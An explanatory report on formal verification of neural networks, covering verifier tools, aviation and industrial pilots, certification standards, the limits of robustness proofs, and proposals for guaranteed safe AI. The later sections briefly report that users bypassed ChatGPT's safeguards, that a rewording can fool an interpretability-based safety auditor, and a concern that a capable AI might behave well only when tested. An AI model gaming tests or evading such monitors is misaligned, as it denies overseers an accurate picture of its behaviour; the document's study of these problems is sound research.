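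Finally, a computed range can include values that the network never outputs. The interval result in the first session is −7 to 5, but the network never returns more than −1.

### A demonstrator for people who do not program

CEA-List also offers an interactive web demonstration of PyRAT. It is free and takes 30 to 60 minutes to explore, according to *PyRAT*, an entry in the AI resource collection of the Dutch organisation Waag. Visitors can change the settings of an analysis and see the mathematical operations behind it. The applications range from aircraft collision avoidance to medical diagnosis.

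Waag recommends it to people who have to discuss AI in critical settings with worried clients, but classes it as advanced, so a manager or a policy student will probably need a guide. A useful exercise is to run the same problem with two different settings. If the answer changes from "unknown" to proven, the guide can ask whether the network became safer. The network is no safer than before, because the new settings improved only the analysis.

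### Evidence on learning

No published study appears to have measured what students learn from a course on neural network verification. The nearest evidence is about verifying conventional software. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), master's students each solved two problems in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, one with ChatGPT and one without. They did significantly better with ChatGPT, and how much it helped depended on the quality of their prompts. The experiment measured how well students performed while they had help, but did not measure what they could do afterwards.

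*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people who verify conventional programs, suggests courses in which students specify and verify complete systems instead of working through small, isolated exercises. This advice is based on experience, not measured results. Four sessions are too short for a complete system, but a final project like Stanford's would leave room for one.

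Teachers could gather better evidence themselves with little effort. They could show students several requirements with their property files and verdicts and ask what each verdict guarantees, once before the first session and again some weeks after the last.

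## Use in industry and in certification

Companies in aviation, energy and car manufacturing have tried verifiers on their own networks, but no published case shows a product whose releases routinely depend on a verifier. In the table below, a research study tests a method on a realistic problem, and a pilot applies a verifier to a network that a company uses or is considering.

| Case | Organisations | Subject of the check | Status |
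|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft bearings | Collins Aerospace, EASA | Stability, robustness, monotonicity | Pilot |
| Drone collision avoidance on small computers | Airbus, CEA-List | Agreement with a lookup table | Pilot |
| Broken mooring lines on offshore platforms | Technip Energies, CEA-List | Safety properties | Pilot |
| Weld inspection in a car factory | Renault, CEA-List | Robustness to image changes | Pilot |
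| Aircraft collision-avoidance planner | Collins Aerospace, Boeing | Turning away from an intruder | Research study |
| Simplified aircraft collision avoidance | German Aerospace Center (DLR) | Agreement with a lookup table | Research study |
| Faults in lifts | University of Sassari | Local robustness | Research study |

Some descriptions suggest more routine use. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* calls the tool "already deployed in industrial use cases" and lists Technip Energies, Renault and Airbus. This shows where engineers have run PyRAT, but not that any of the three companies put a network into service on the basis of a proof.

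### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

The best-known aviation case is a joint project of Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. Their April 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), is about a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, the application behind the Collins benchmark described earlier. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error has no immediate effect on an aircraft in flight.

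Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that his colleagues at Collins checked data quality with statistical methods, verified stability, robustness and monotonicity, and assessed how well the methods scale. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for several of the agency's key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models. The summary does not recommend a particular tool or report the number of proofs and timeouts. The competition's version of the properties is easy for current tools.

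*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Collins team made the same application manageable to verify. The requirements were global: they applied to every possible reading. The team replaced each requirement with a set of local properties, one for the neighbourhood of each point in the test data, and gave these to an existing verifier. The team used bound propagation and, when the bounds were too loose, searched for counterexamples by simulation.

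The replacement is the weak point because the network takes hundreds of inputs, and even a box that spans a tenth of the range of each of 400 inputs fills only 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the input space. Proofs around the test points therefore apply to future flights only if their readings stay close to those points. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge this and leave both the experimental evidence and a mathematical limit on the approximation to later work.

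Clavière's talk *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents later work at Collins on a related problem, bounding a network's error on unseen inputs. Such bounds are usually statistical and hold with some level of confidence, but Clavière wants a mathematical guarantee.

One simple bound of this kind works as follows. Suppose the network's error is at most e at every known point, and no input is further than d from a known point. If the network's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the true quantity by at most K, then the error anywhere is at most

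e + (L + K)·d.

With e = 0.1, L = 2, K = 1 and d = 0.05, that gives 0.25. A verifier can supply L, but K has to come from knowledge of the physics. The method also suits only networks with few inputs, because with five inputs, halving d takes 32 times as many known points.

### Collision avoidance with a lookup table in reserve

Cofer also describes a study in which he, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev used Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They found that the aircraft always turns away, as it should, from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. This is probably the clearest published example of engineers learning something new about an industrial network from a verifier.

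Airbus has instead used verification as part of the design. ACAS Xu was originally a huge table that lists the right advisory for each situation. A network can replace most of the table and takes up far less memory, but it gives some wrong answers. In a design by Mathieu Damour and colleagues, the developers divide the input space into boxes and use a verifier to check whether the network agrees with the table everywhere in each box. They store the table entries for every box where the verifier can't confirm agreement. In flight, the system uses the stored entries if the current situation lies in one of these boxes, and runs the network otherwise.

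With this approach, a timeout increases memory use but does not compromise safety, because the undecided box goes into the store. The first version covered 304,000 boxes, with fixed speeds and a single value for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. A fast bound propagation tool checked the boxes first, and two slower solvers took those it left undecided. The network needed 122 to 218 megabytes, depending on its design, and the stored entries needed at most 162 kilobytes. Lemesle and colleagues report that Airbus later used PyRAT to apply the idea to networks with 8-bit numbers, which suit small onboard computers.

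Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built an open-source version for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They ran the network on every point of the table's grid instead of using the verifier, and stored the points where the network was wrong, which were at most 3% of the grid in their best designs. The combined system was smaller than the table by almost three orders of magnitude for turning and by more than one for climbing or descending.

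Its answers match the table at every grid point, but the check doesn't cover the space between the points. A verifier can cover that space, as it did for the earlier boxes. Without one, the system has to round each sensor reading to a grid point for the guarantee to apply. Size remains a problem, because the tables for the real systems are up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones.

Other aviation work is at an earlier stage. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* announces a 2025 tutorial about networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance. These networks are called surrogates because they imitate a slower calculation, which engineers can compare their outputs with.

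### Oil platforms, welds and road signs

CEA developed PyRAT partly because an industrial customer, Technip Energies, wanted assurance that neural networks in critical systems would cope with imprecise sensors and cyberattacks. CEA adapted the ideas behind Frama-C, its analyser for C programs, to networks written in Python. Lemesle and colleagues say that the partners defined and verified safety properties for a network that detects the failure of mooring lines, which hold a floating platform in place, but they give no figures.

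Renault's case, which involves images of welds on a production line, is part of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI. CEA-List developed the specification platform CAISAR for this programme. In the same programme, PyRAT proved local robustness for image classifiers with inputs of up to 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 values. There are no public figures for how many images it could handle or how large the changes to them were.

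CEA-List also writes that PyRAT can verify that a network will still recognise road signs in rain or low light. Low light is fairly easy to express as a formula. If darkness multiplies every pixel by the same factor between 0.5 and 1, only that factor varies, however many pixels the image has. Rain is much harder, because someone must first describe mathematically every way drops can fall across a picture. Lemesle and colleagues, from the same laboratory, are more cautious and treat such meaning-based properties of images as an open question.

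### Proof and detection against patch attacks

In October 2025, CEA-List presented a combination of two of its tools, PyRAT and PARTICUL, to protect image recognition. One of the threats is a patch attack, in which someone places a small printed pattern next to an object so that the network misidentifies the object.

Local robustness covers slight changes to every pixel, whereas a patch changes a few pixels drastically. A proof against patches is possible in principle, but a 50 by 50 pixel patch fits into a 224 by 224 pixel image in 30,625 positions. Each position is a separate input set in which 7,500 colour values can vary freely. Bounds on such sets will usually be too loose to prove anything about a large network.

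CEA-List's *Countering threats to artificial intelligence systems* describes using two tools together. PyRAT proves that a network is robust to small, bounded disturbances before it is deployed. PARTICUL learns to detect parts that recur in the training images and scores how confidently it finds them in a new image. A low score after deployment is a warning that something is wrong with the input. CEA-List describes PARTICUL's detection as empirical, so a patch that leaves the expected parts visible might go undetected. The announcement names no company that uses the two tools together.

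### Lifts, trains and hospitals

Pandolfo and Pulina, at the University of Sassari, worked on lift control with two small networks, one that identifies the type of fault and one that estimates its severity. They certified the local robustness of both networks and recommend small networks for such tasks.

*Formal Methods in Industry* counts railways among the well-known successes of formal methods for conventional software, along with cloud security and the machines that make computer chips. The rail industry therefore has people who understand proofs, but no comparable rail case with a neural network seems to have been published. In medicine, the published work consists mainly of experiments on public datasets, and in computer systems, it consists of benchmarks such as the database networks in the competition.

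### Where a proof fits in an approval process

Developers of conventional aircraft software follow a V-shaped process, working down from requirements to code and then back up through tests. For systems with learned components, EASA extends the V to a W by adding steps in the middle for data management, training and verification of the trained model.

Conventional standards also expect developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. If a line has no requirement behind it, a reviewer can ask what it is for. Cofer points out that this doesn't work for a network, since no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Training may have introduced behaviour that nobody asked for, and somebody has to find other evidence that it hasn't. He outlines the process that an industry committee was drafting in 2023:

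1. The developers define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system must work. They collect data that represent it, and train the network to a performance target.
2. They verify the trained network. It should handle new inputs between the training points (generalisation), react mildly to small disturbances (stability), and behave acceptably near the limits of its domain (robustness).
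3. They implement the network on the aircraft's computer using conventional methods.
4. They show that the implementation preserves the properties proved in step 2 and fits the target hardware.

A verifier helps mostly in step 2. It may be needed again in step 4, particularly if the developers store the weights in fewer bits. The terms can be confusing, because what this report calls local robustness is closer to what aviation engineers call stability.

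EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis to make a broader comparison of methods. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) gives the consortium's opinion and doesn't bind the agency. Numalis sells a formal verification tool, but the assessment doesn't especially favour such tools. The table shows part of the comparison. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement. Bias and variance are two kinds of error that arise from training.

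| Question | Formal methods | Statistical methods | Empirical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the training algorithm stable? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Is the trained network stable? | Suitable | Suitable | Limited confidence |
| How large are bias and variance? | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Does the network handle rare extreme cases? | Combined with statistics | Suitable | Specific catastrophic scenarios only |
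| Which states can the system reach? | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| Does the method scale? | Yes, but locally | Yes, by sampling | Needs people |

Only formal methods suit the question about reachable states, because answering it requires a strong guarantee about everything that can happen. But they can't replace the work on data. If the training data contain no landings in snow, a proof of stability around the existing data won't reveal the omission. The consortium recommends combining methods and says that most properties provable with current technology are local. This is hard to reconcile with EASA's guidance, which, as Christensen and colleagues summarise it, calls for evidence that the model is stable and robust across the whole operational design domain.

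The evidence required depends on how serious a failure could be. Aviation uses five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. Cofer, whose company promotes formal methods, suggests two places to start. For level D, where failures have minor effects, he thinks that testing the network as a black box may be nearly enough. For higher levels, up to A, he would accept only simple networks with a few numerical inputs of known range, and no images. Developers would have to justify the claim that these networks have no unintended behaviour, but they could use ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data instead of formal methods.

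Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown that conventional assurance can work up to level C for a few learned systems, including one that reads runway signs. They consider the standard methods insufficient for levels A and B.

In Cofer's examples, the networks that are easiest to verify, such as those for fuel measurement or ACAS Xu, mostly replace an existing method to save memory or computing time. Neural networks have the greatest advantage in perception, but the networks used there are also the largest and their requirements are the least clear.

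### Runtime monitoring

If engineers can't prove enough about a network in advance, they can limit the damage it could do in operation. Collins demonstrated such a design for collision avoidance with a test aircraft and an intruder aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each generate a plan. A runtime assurance program then predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the plans and selects one. The team also tested the design with a deliberately defective network and with moving bad weather.

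Existing standards cover the monitor and the backup planner because both are conventional programs, and the network can be of any size. But the monitor has to intervene early enough for the backup to work. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at 250 metres per second and the backup manoeuvre takes 20 seconds. The monitor has to switch while they are still 5 kilometres apart. If it predicts only 15 seconds ahead, it first detects the danger at 3.75 kilometres, which is too late. The backup also has to fly the aircraft adequately, so this design suits tasks that a conventional program can already do safely, if less well than the network.

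Other monitors check the input, including PARTICUL and one generated by the MathWorks product mentioned earlier. A particularly simple kind checks whether the current input lies in the set that a proof covers. For ACAS Xu, that means comparing five numbers with their limits, and the system can switch to the lookup table if any of them falls outside. Without such a check, the pilot or operator gets no warning when the system leaves the conditions for which its property was proven.

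Testing the whole system is still necessary. In its ACAS Xu project, MathWorks puts the verified networks into a simulation of the complete system and runs encounters from start to finish, because proofs about single advisories don't cover the feedback loop.

### Tool qualification

An aviation authority also needs a reason to trust the tool that produced a proof. Under DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aircraft software, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. To qualify a tool, the developer produces evidence that it is reliable enough for that use in that project. This involves writing down what the tool must do, testing that it does so, and keeping the version under control.

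Tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. TQL-1 is for tools that could introduce an error into the most critical software. A neural network verifier can't do that, but it can miss an error, so it would normally fall under TQL-5. It would need TQL-4 if its proofs allowed the developer to drop other checks on software of assurance level A or B.

No published record shows that anyone has qualified a neural network verifier. The competition tools would be hard to qualify, since many change every few weeks and have no written requirements to test against. False proofs like those SoundnessBench exposed would also be hard to explain to a certification authority. Proof certificates can avoid much of this difficulty, because if a small checker examines every proof, the developer can concentrate on qualifying the checker.

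### What the rules require

None of the main documents requires a formal proof for a neural network.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | In force since 2023, voluntary | Explains how to use it |
| EASA's concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | Permits it as one way to meet certain objectives |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | In development | Expected to be one source of evidence |
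| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Does not mention it |

The international standard from ISO/IEC (2023) is the only one of the four that is specifically about formal methods. It covers four properties: stability (the region over which a network's decision stays the same), sensitivity (how much the output varies), relevance (which inputs are responsible for a result), and reachability (which states a system can get into). It also discusses which kinds of network the methods suit and where they belong in the life cycle. A company has to follow the standard only if a contract or a regulator requires it.

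EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them under human oversight. The agency supports the use of formal methods. It said when announcing ForMuLA that the project had identified some of them as efficient ways to comply with certification objectives, though an applicant may offer other evidence. EASA moved from guidance toward regulation in November 2025, when it published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and asked for comments.

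The standard that Cofer's committee was drafting, ED-324/ARP6983, is a joint project of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE. Kirov described it as still in development in a 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, and in August Christensen and colleagues called it forthcoming. Airbus has nevertheless prepared a certification approach, modelled on the draft, for its hybrid collision-avoidance system. It can do so because the lookup table is a complete specification. Showing that the hybrid system matches the table everywhere therefore verifies every requirement at once, an argument that few other networks allow.

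Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness and calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

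The Act leaves aircraft, cars and trains mostly to their own sectors' laws, and future rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA's rulemaking therefore matters more to an aircraft supplier than Article 15 does.

### Why so few companies use verifiers

There appears to be no published survey of engineers about neural network verifiers. The nearest is *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, which draws on 30 interviews about verifying conventional software. The interviewers asked people to recall one success and one failure, and asked how verification fits into their workflow, which parts take the most time, and what keeps others from adopting it. Someone could ask the engineers at Collins, Airbus, Renault and Technip Energies nearly the same questions. For now, the evidence on obstacles to using neural network verifiers comes from project reports, often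 written by people who build the tools.

**Network size** is the obstacle with the best evidence. EASA named it as the main challenge following ForMuLA, and few tools overcome it, according to the consortium's comparison. But *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification instead, overstates the problem when it argues that formal methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That is hard to reconcile with the robustness proofs for classifiers with 150,528 inputs and with many results from the 2026 competition. The paper argues more convincingly that access is a problem, because a verifier needs the weights, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have them.

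**Vague requirements.** *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, lists the difficulty of defining meaningful regions and changes as a limitation of every method for proving robustness around a point. The problem is not limited to images. In 2026, CEA-List wrote that current tools don't make full use of the languages available for describing a network's intended behaviour. An engineer may therefore write down a requirement and find no tool that accepts all of it.

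**Skills and effort.** *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* describes outdated dependencies and having to repeatedly convert the network and data into formats that the tools accept. The paper also reports that most of the examples supplied with the tools are for classification. This is inconvenient in industry, where networks often estimate a quantity, such as a bearing's remaining life. The choice of architecture, the paper adds, can make verification difficult or impossible. A company that brings in a verification expert only after training may have to retrain the network.

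There is little evidence that licence cost affects industrial use much. None of the industrial accounts mentions it as a barrier, and Marabou is free for commercial use. A solver's price is probably small compared with the salary of someone who knows how to state the properties to verify.

**Weak demand from regulators.** The rules permit proofs but do not require them, so a supplier can often choose dense testing, a runtime monitor or a design without a neural network instead. This obstacle could change more quickly than the others. If an authority accepted a proof in place of a costly test campaign, companies would have a financial reason to learn the tools, but no such decision has become public.

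### What adopters say they gained

The most concrete benefit of verification is finding faults. While the Boeing network was still a research model that its developers could retrain, Marabou revealed that the network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft.

Airbus gained a design that could fit a large table into a small computer. It uses the neural network's answers where PyRAT can confirm them and the table's answers elsewhere. This may be the best argument for using a verifier in a product today, because the verifier doesn't need to succeed everywhere and each extra proof saves memory.

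According to Cofer's slides, one of Collins's goals for ForMuLA was for EASA to validate formal methods as a way to meet key objectives, which would position the company as a leader in the area. A supplier that helps to shape the guidance will find it easier to follow later. Collins also has a reason to present the results favourably, as does CEA-List, which licenses PyRAT.

None of these organisations has published how many hours the work took, what it cost, or whether it replaced any testing. An engineering manager who has to justify a first project would learn more from that information than from another successful demonstration.

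## What a proof about a network does and does not guarantee

An engineering manager who reads "unsat" in a report usually wants to know whether the aircraft, car or controller is safe. Even if the verifier is right, that conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The property captures the requirement.
2. The input set covers the inputs that will occur.
3. The sensors deliver such inputs.
4. The rest of the system behaves as the engineers modelled it.
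5. The program in the product matches the network that the verifier checked.

A verifier checks none of them.

### How each premise can fail

The YOLO benchmark shows how a property can fall short of a requirement. Its network divides a picture into 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 in all, each with a guess at the object inside. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence after any small change to the picture. It doesn't constrain the other 844 boxes, so a network could satisfy it and still report a pedestrian on an empty road, making the car brake unnecessarily. A second property could limit false detections, but someone has to think of it first. The best evidence that the properties capture the requirement is therefore a review by people who know the application. ACAS Xu is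 strong in this respect because, as Cordeiro and colleagues recount, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated the original properties.

Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around known examples. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera may move by up to 0.00001 metres or turn by up to 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering 10 centimetres of movement would take 5,000 such regions laid end to end, covering a 10-degree turn would take 20,000, and covering every combination of the two would take 100 million for a single object. A team can measure coverage by replaying inputs recorded in real operation and counting how many lie inside a proven region.

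A verifier has no formula for the images a camera produces. The LinearizeNN benchmark, about steering a taxiing aircraft, supplies one by placing a second neural network in front of the controller. This network generates a camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two values that represent other changes in the scene. This makes proofs about positions possible, but they cover only images that the generator can produce. A wet taxiway or dirt on the lens may give the controller an image outside that range, and it could steer the wrong way from a position that the proof seems to cover. Engineers can check how closely the generator matches real images by taking recorded images from known positions, searching for the two scene values that bring the generated image closest to each one, and measuring the remaining difference.

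A second sensor can also help. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard calculation. If two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² cases. Two detectors that each miss one object in 1,000 would then both miss one in a million. But fog can blind two cameras at once, so the independence needs separate evidence.

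The stability proofs for the quadrotor benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, apply to a network's imitation of the physics, and the real machine may move differently. A margin can absorb the difference. Suppose the real next state is never further than e from the predicted state g(x), and the energy-like function V changes by at most L per unit of distance. V at the real next state is then at most V(g(x)) + L·e, so it is enough for the verifier to prove

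V(g(x)) < V(x) − L·e.

With L = 4 and e = 0.01, V has to fall by more than 0.04 at every step. That is impossible once V is below 0.04, because V is never negative. The proof would therefore show that the quadrotor gets close to its target, but not that it settles there. Flight tests can supply a value for e, but only for the conditions tested. People are harder to model than a quadrotor because they adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them, which would undermine a safety assessment based on earlier traffic.

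The fifth premise fails if the product runs something other than the verified file. For example, a company that runs the original tree of database networks can't rely on proofs about the single network that replaced it in the NN4Sys benchmark. Comparing file hashes and outputs catches such differences, and a margin can allow for rounding. The hardware may still alter the network later. In a common 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Error-correcting memory and regular checks of the stored weights reduce this risk.

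Doubts about a proof's premises add up. If each of five premises has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 10%, however good the proof is. Once a project has proved its main properties, better evidence for its weakest premise will often help more than another week of verification.

### Local robustness as a substitute for safety

A robustness proof for a test image covers only the inputs in a box around that image. If a verifier proves robustness around each of 200 test images, the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all 200 boxes, so none of the proofs applies to it. The share of robust images is therefore not a safety score.

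If the 200 images are a random sample of those the network will process, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the network lacks robustness on at most about 1.5% of such images. The competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results don't support even this statistical estimate, because the proposers removed the easy images first.

A robust network can be wrong. A network that labels every picture "speed limit 50" is perfectly robust at any radius, because its output never changes. In the traffic-sign benchmark, one network recognised 96.45% of German signs but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the test included only the 15 kinds of sign found in both datasets. If that network misclassifies a Chinese sign, a robustness proof guarantees that it also misclassifies every slightly altered copy.

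A larger radius doesn't solve this, because a large enough radius includes images with a different correct answer. Changing the 30 on a speed limit sign to an 80 alters only a small part of the picture, and a network that gives the same answer across a radius containing both images can't tell the two signs apart.

A useful classifier cannot be robust at every input. It gives at least two different answers, so there is a boundary between them, and a tiny change to an input right next to that boundary can change its class. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a compromise called confidence-based robustness, which allows such changes close to the boundary and forbids them elsewhere. It doesn't depend on test images, but it is more complicated to specify and verify, and a network that is confidently wrong can still satisfy it.

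Local robustness means that a small change to the input, whether from noise or an attacker, can't overturn a particular decision. This matters most when the decision is correct, so a safety argument also needs evidence that the network is accurate on inputs from the actual application.

### Properties over a whole state space

Control problems allow a stronger kind of property. In the cersyve benchmark, the input set is every state the system could be in within fixed limits, so the proof doesn't depend on test samples. The benchmark has nine control tasks, with states of two to six numbers. A small network, called a certificate, marks out the safe states.

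A water tank shows the principle. Its level x can be anything from 0 to 10 metres but must never exceed 8. At each step, the controller moves the level halfway toward 5, so the next level is 0.5x + 2.5. Suppose the certificate marks every level up to 7 as safe. The verifier then has to prove two statements:

if x ≤ 7, then x ≤ 8

if x ≤ 7, then 0.5x + 2.5 ≤ 7

Both are true, because 0.5x + 2.5 is at most 6 when x is at most 7. A tank that starts at or below 7 metres therefore stays within that limit at every later step, which no number of local robustness proofs would establish.

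But the conclusion depends on the equation. If rain adds up to 1 metre per step, the level still can't pass 7, because 6 + 1 = 7. If it adds 2 metres per step, a tank that starts at 7 rises to 8, then 8.5, and keeps climbing toward 9. The proof also assumes that the sensor reports the right level, that the controller acts on time, and that the level doesn't exceed 8 between steps.

The set of safe states needs a separate check. A certificate that marks no states as safe is useless, but it satisfies both statements because there is no state for which either could fail. An engineer should confirm that the set includes the states in which the system normally operates, and that the system starts in one of them.

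This approach works for tanks and simple vehicles because a few numbers describe the whole situation and an equation gives the next state. A camera image has thousands of values, and no simple equation predicts the next image. A generator like the one in LinearizeNN reduces the image to a few numbers, but the proof again depends on how well the generated images match real ones.

### How large a network can be

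The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, while the two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 each. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of what verifiers can handle, and the number of inputs that vary matters at least as much.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values |
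| cGAN, generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| TLL Verify Bench, artificial functions | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| ViT, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| cersyve, control | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |

VGG-16's first layer has about 3.2 million nodes, but each depends on only a 3 by 3 patch of the picture. If a single pixel varies, at most 576 of these nodes can change, and the verifier can treat the rest as fixed numbers. The affected area grows in later layers, but the problem is still far smaller than if every pixel varied. The 18 VGG-16 instances range between these extremes, so "verified a network with 138 million parameters" could describe a proof of almost any difficulty. The TLL networks also look larger than they are, because many of their weights are zero.

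Transformers are difficult to verify at any size. Their attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input, and bounds on such products loosen quickly. Even for the competition's simplified models, the winning tool left more than a third of the properties unproven.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations of bound propagation need the weights and bound coefficients to fit on a single graphics processor. They adapted two techniques from large-model training to the α,β-CROWN software so that several processors can share the memory load. This should let verifiers load larger networks, but extra memory does not tighten loose bounds.

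### What researchers have proved about language models

Language models are transformers that repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Work from 2026 includes formal results about parts of these models and about single predictions, but no proof that a chatbot will behave safely in a conversation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests on two models. BERT-tiny has 4.4 million parameters and classifies sentences, and its test used 100 samples of eight tokens each. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and chooses among 50,257 possible next tokens. Calculating how every token's score responds to the input was intractable, so the method analyses only a selection of scores in detail. It also estimates part of its bound from 20 samples, so its "certified" next-token results are not strict proofs.

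Even a strict proof of this kind would cover only one token. If it showed that every prompt in a set leads to the same next token, one could append that token to each prompt and repeat the proof for the following token. Covering an answer of 100 tokens would take 100 such proofs, and they would show only that every prompt in the set leads to the same answer, which could still be harmful.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study whether swapping a word for a synonym can change how a language model is explained. Researchers often explain these models using replacement networks, which imitate one part of the model but have features that people can label. A safety auditor might block a request because the active features concern growing a pathogen. In one example, a synonym changed the dominant features from the biological sense of "culture" to workplace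 culture, so the same auditor would have allowed the request. They found this sensitivity in five families of open models with up to about two billion parameters.

They then used verification to bound how far a replacement network can differ from the part it imitates. They enclosed the numerical representations of each word's synonyms in one region, so that together the regions covered every sentence made by swapping in synonyms. For the first layer of GPT-2, they proved that one kind of replacement network typically differs from the original by less than 1 in every value. A difference of 1 is substantial, since rewording a sentence can change the model's own values by as much. The bound grew in later layers. The differences they found using attacks also grew, so loose bounds alone don't explain the increase.

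Retraining one replacement network with verification in mind cut its proven gap by about 90%. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three could be proved to remain among the strongest after rewording. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

These proofs cover individual layers. Verifiers can't yet carry a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the input set for each layer from values that altered sentences had produced there. That set may leave out values that other rewordings would produce, so a proof about a layer is weaker than a proof about every rewording of the original sentence.

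Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, two of whom develop NeuralSAT. Its subtitle is "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a way of representing sets of values, for example as zonotopes. A proof about a large model needs more than a suitable representation, so the title does not imply that anyone has verified such a model.

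### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than controllers and classifiers. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Clark Barrett, a co-inventor of Reluplex, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate with quantitative guarantees that the systems are safe. They compare this with the strict certification of aircraft and nuclear power plants.

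The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model is the main addition to the methods described so far. For example, those methods can prove that a medical network never recommends more than a given dose, but proving anything about the dose's effect requires a model of the patient.

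Dalrymple and colleagues begin their argument with the weakness of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also worry that a capable system could recognise a test and behave well only during it, which more tests of the same kind would not reveal. They point out that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4%. This comparison supports the use of theory more strongly than it supports formal proof, since bridge builders also rely on safety margins and inspections.

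The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, took up these ideas in a funding programme called Safeguarded AI.

### Objections and replies

The proposal needs a definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is hard to give. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but that requires reading its beliefs, and the GPT-2 results suggest that current methods are not dependable enough. Using a simpler measure that usually goes along with harm is also risky, because a system that optimises strongly against the measure may find the cases where the two differ.

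Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are narrower. One could require, for example, that a DNA synthesiser never produce certain pathogens. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. It is easier to define a collision than the correct recognition of every object on a road. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. That is true of much of training, but less so of testing, where a person can judge an answer without having defined harm beforehand. The difficulty is therefore widespread, but their reply doesn't remove it.

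Critics can also argue that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

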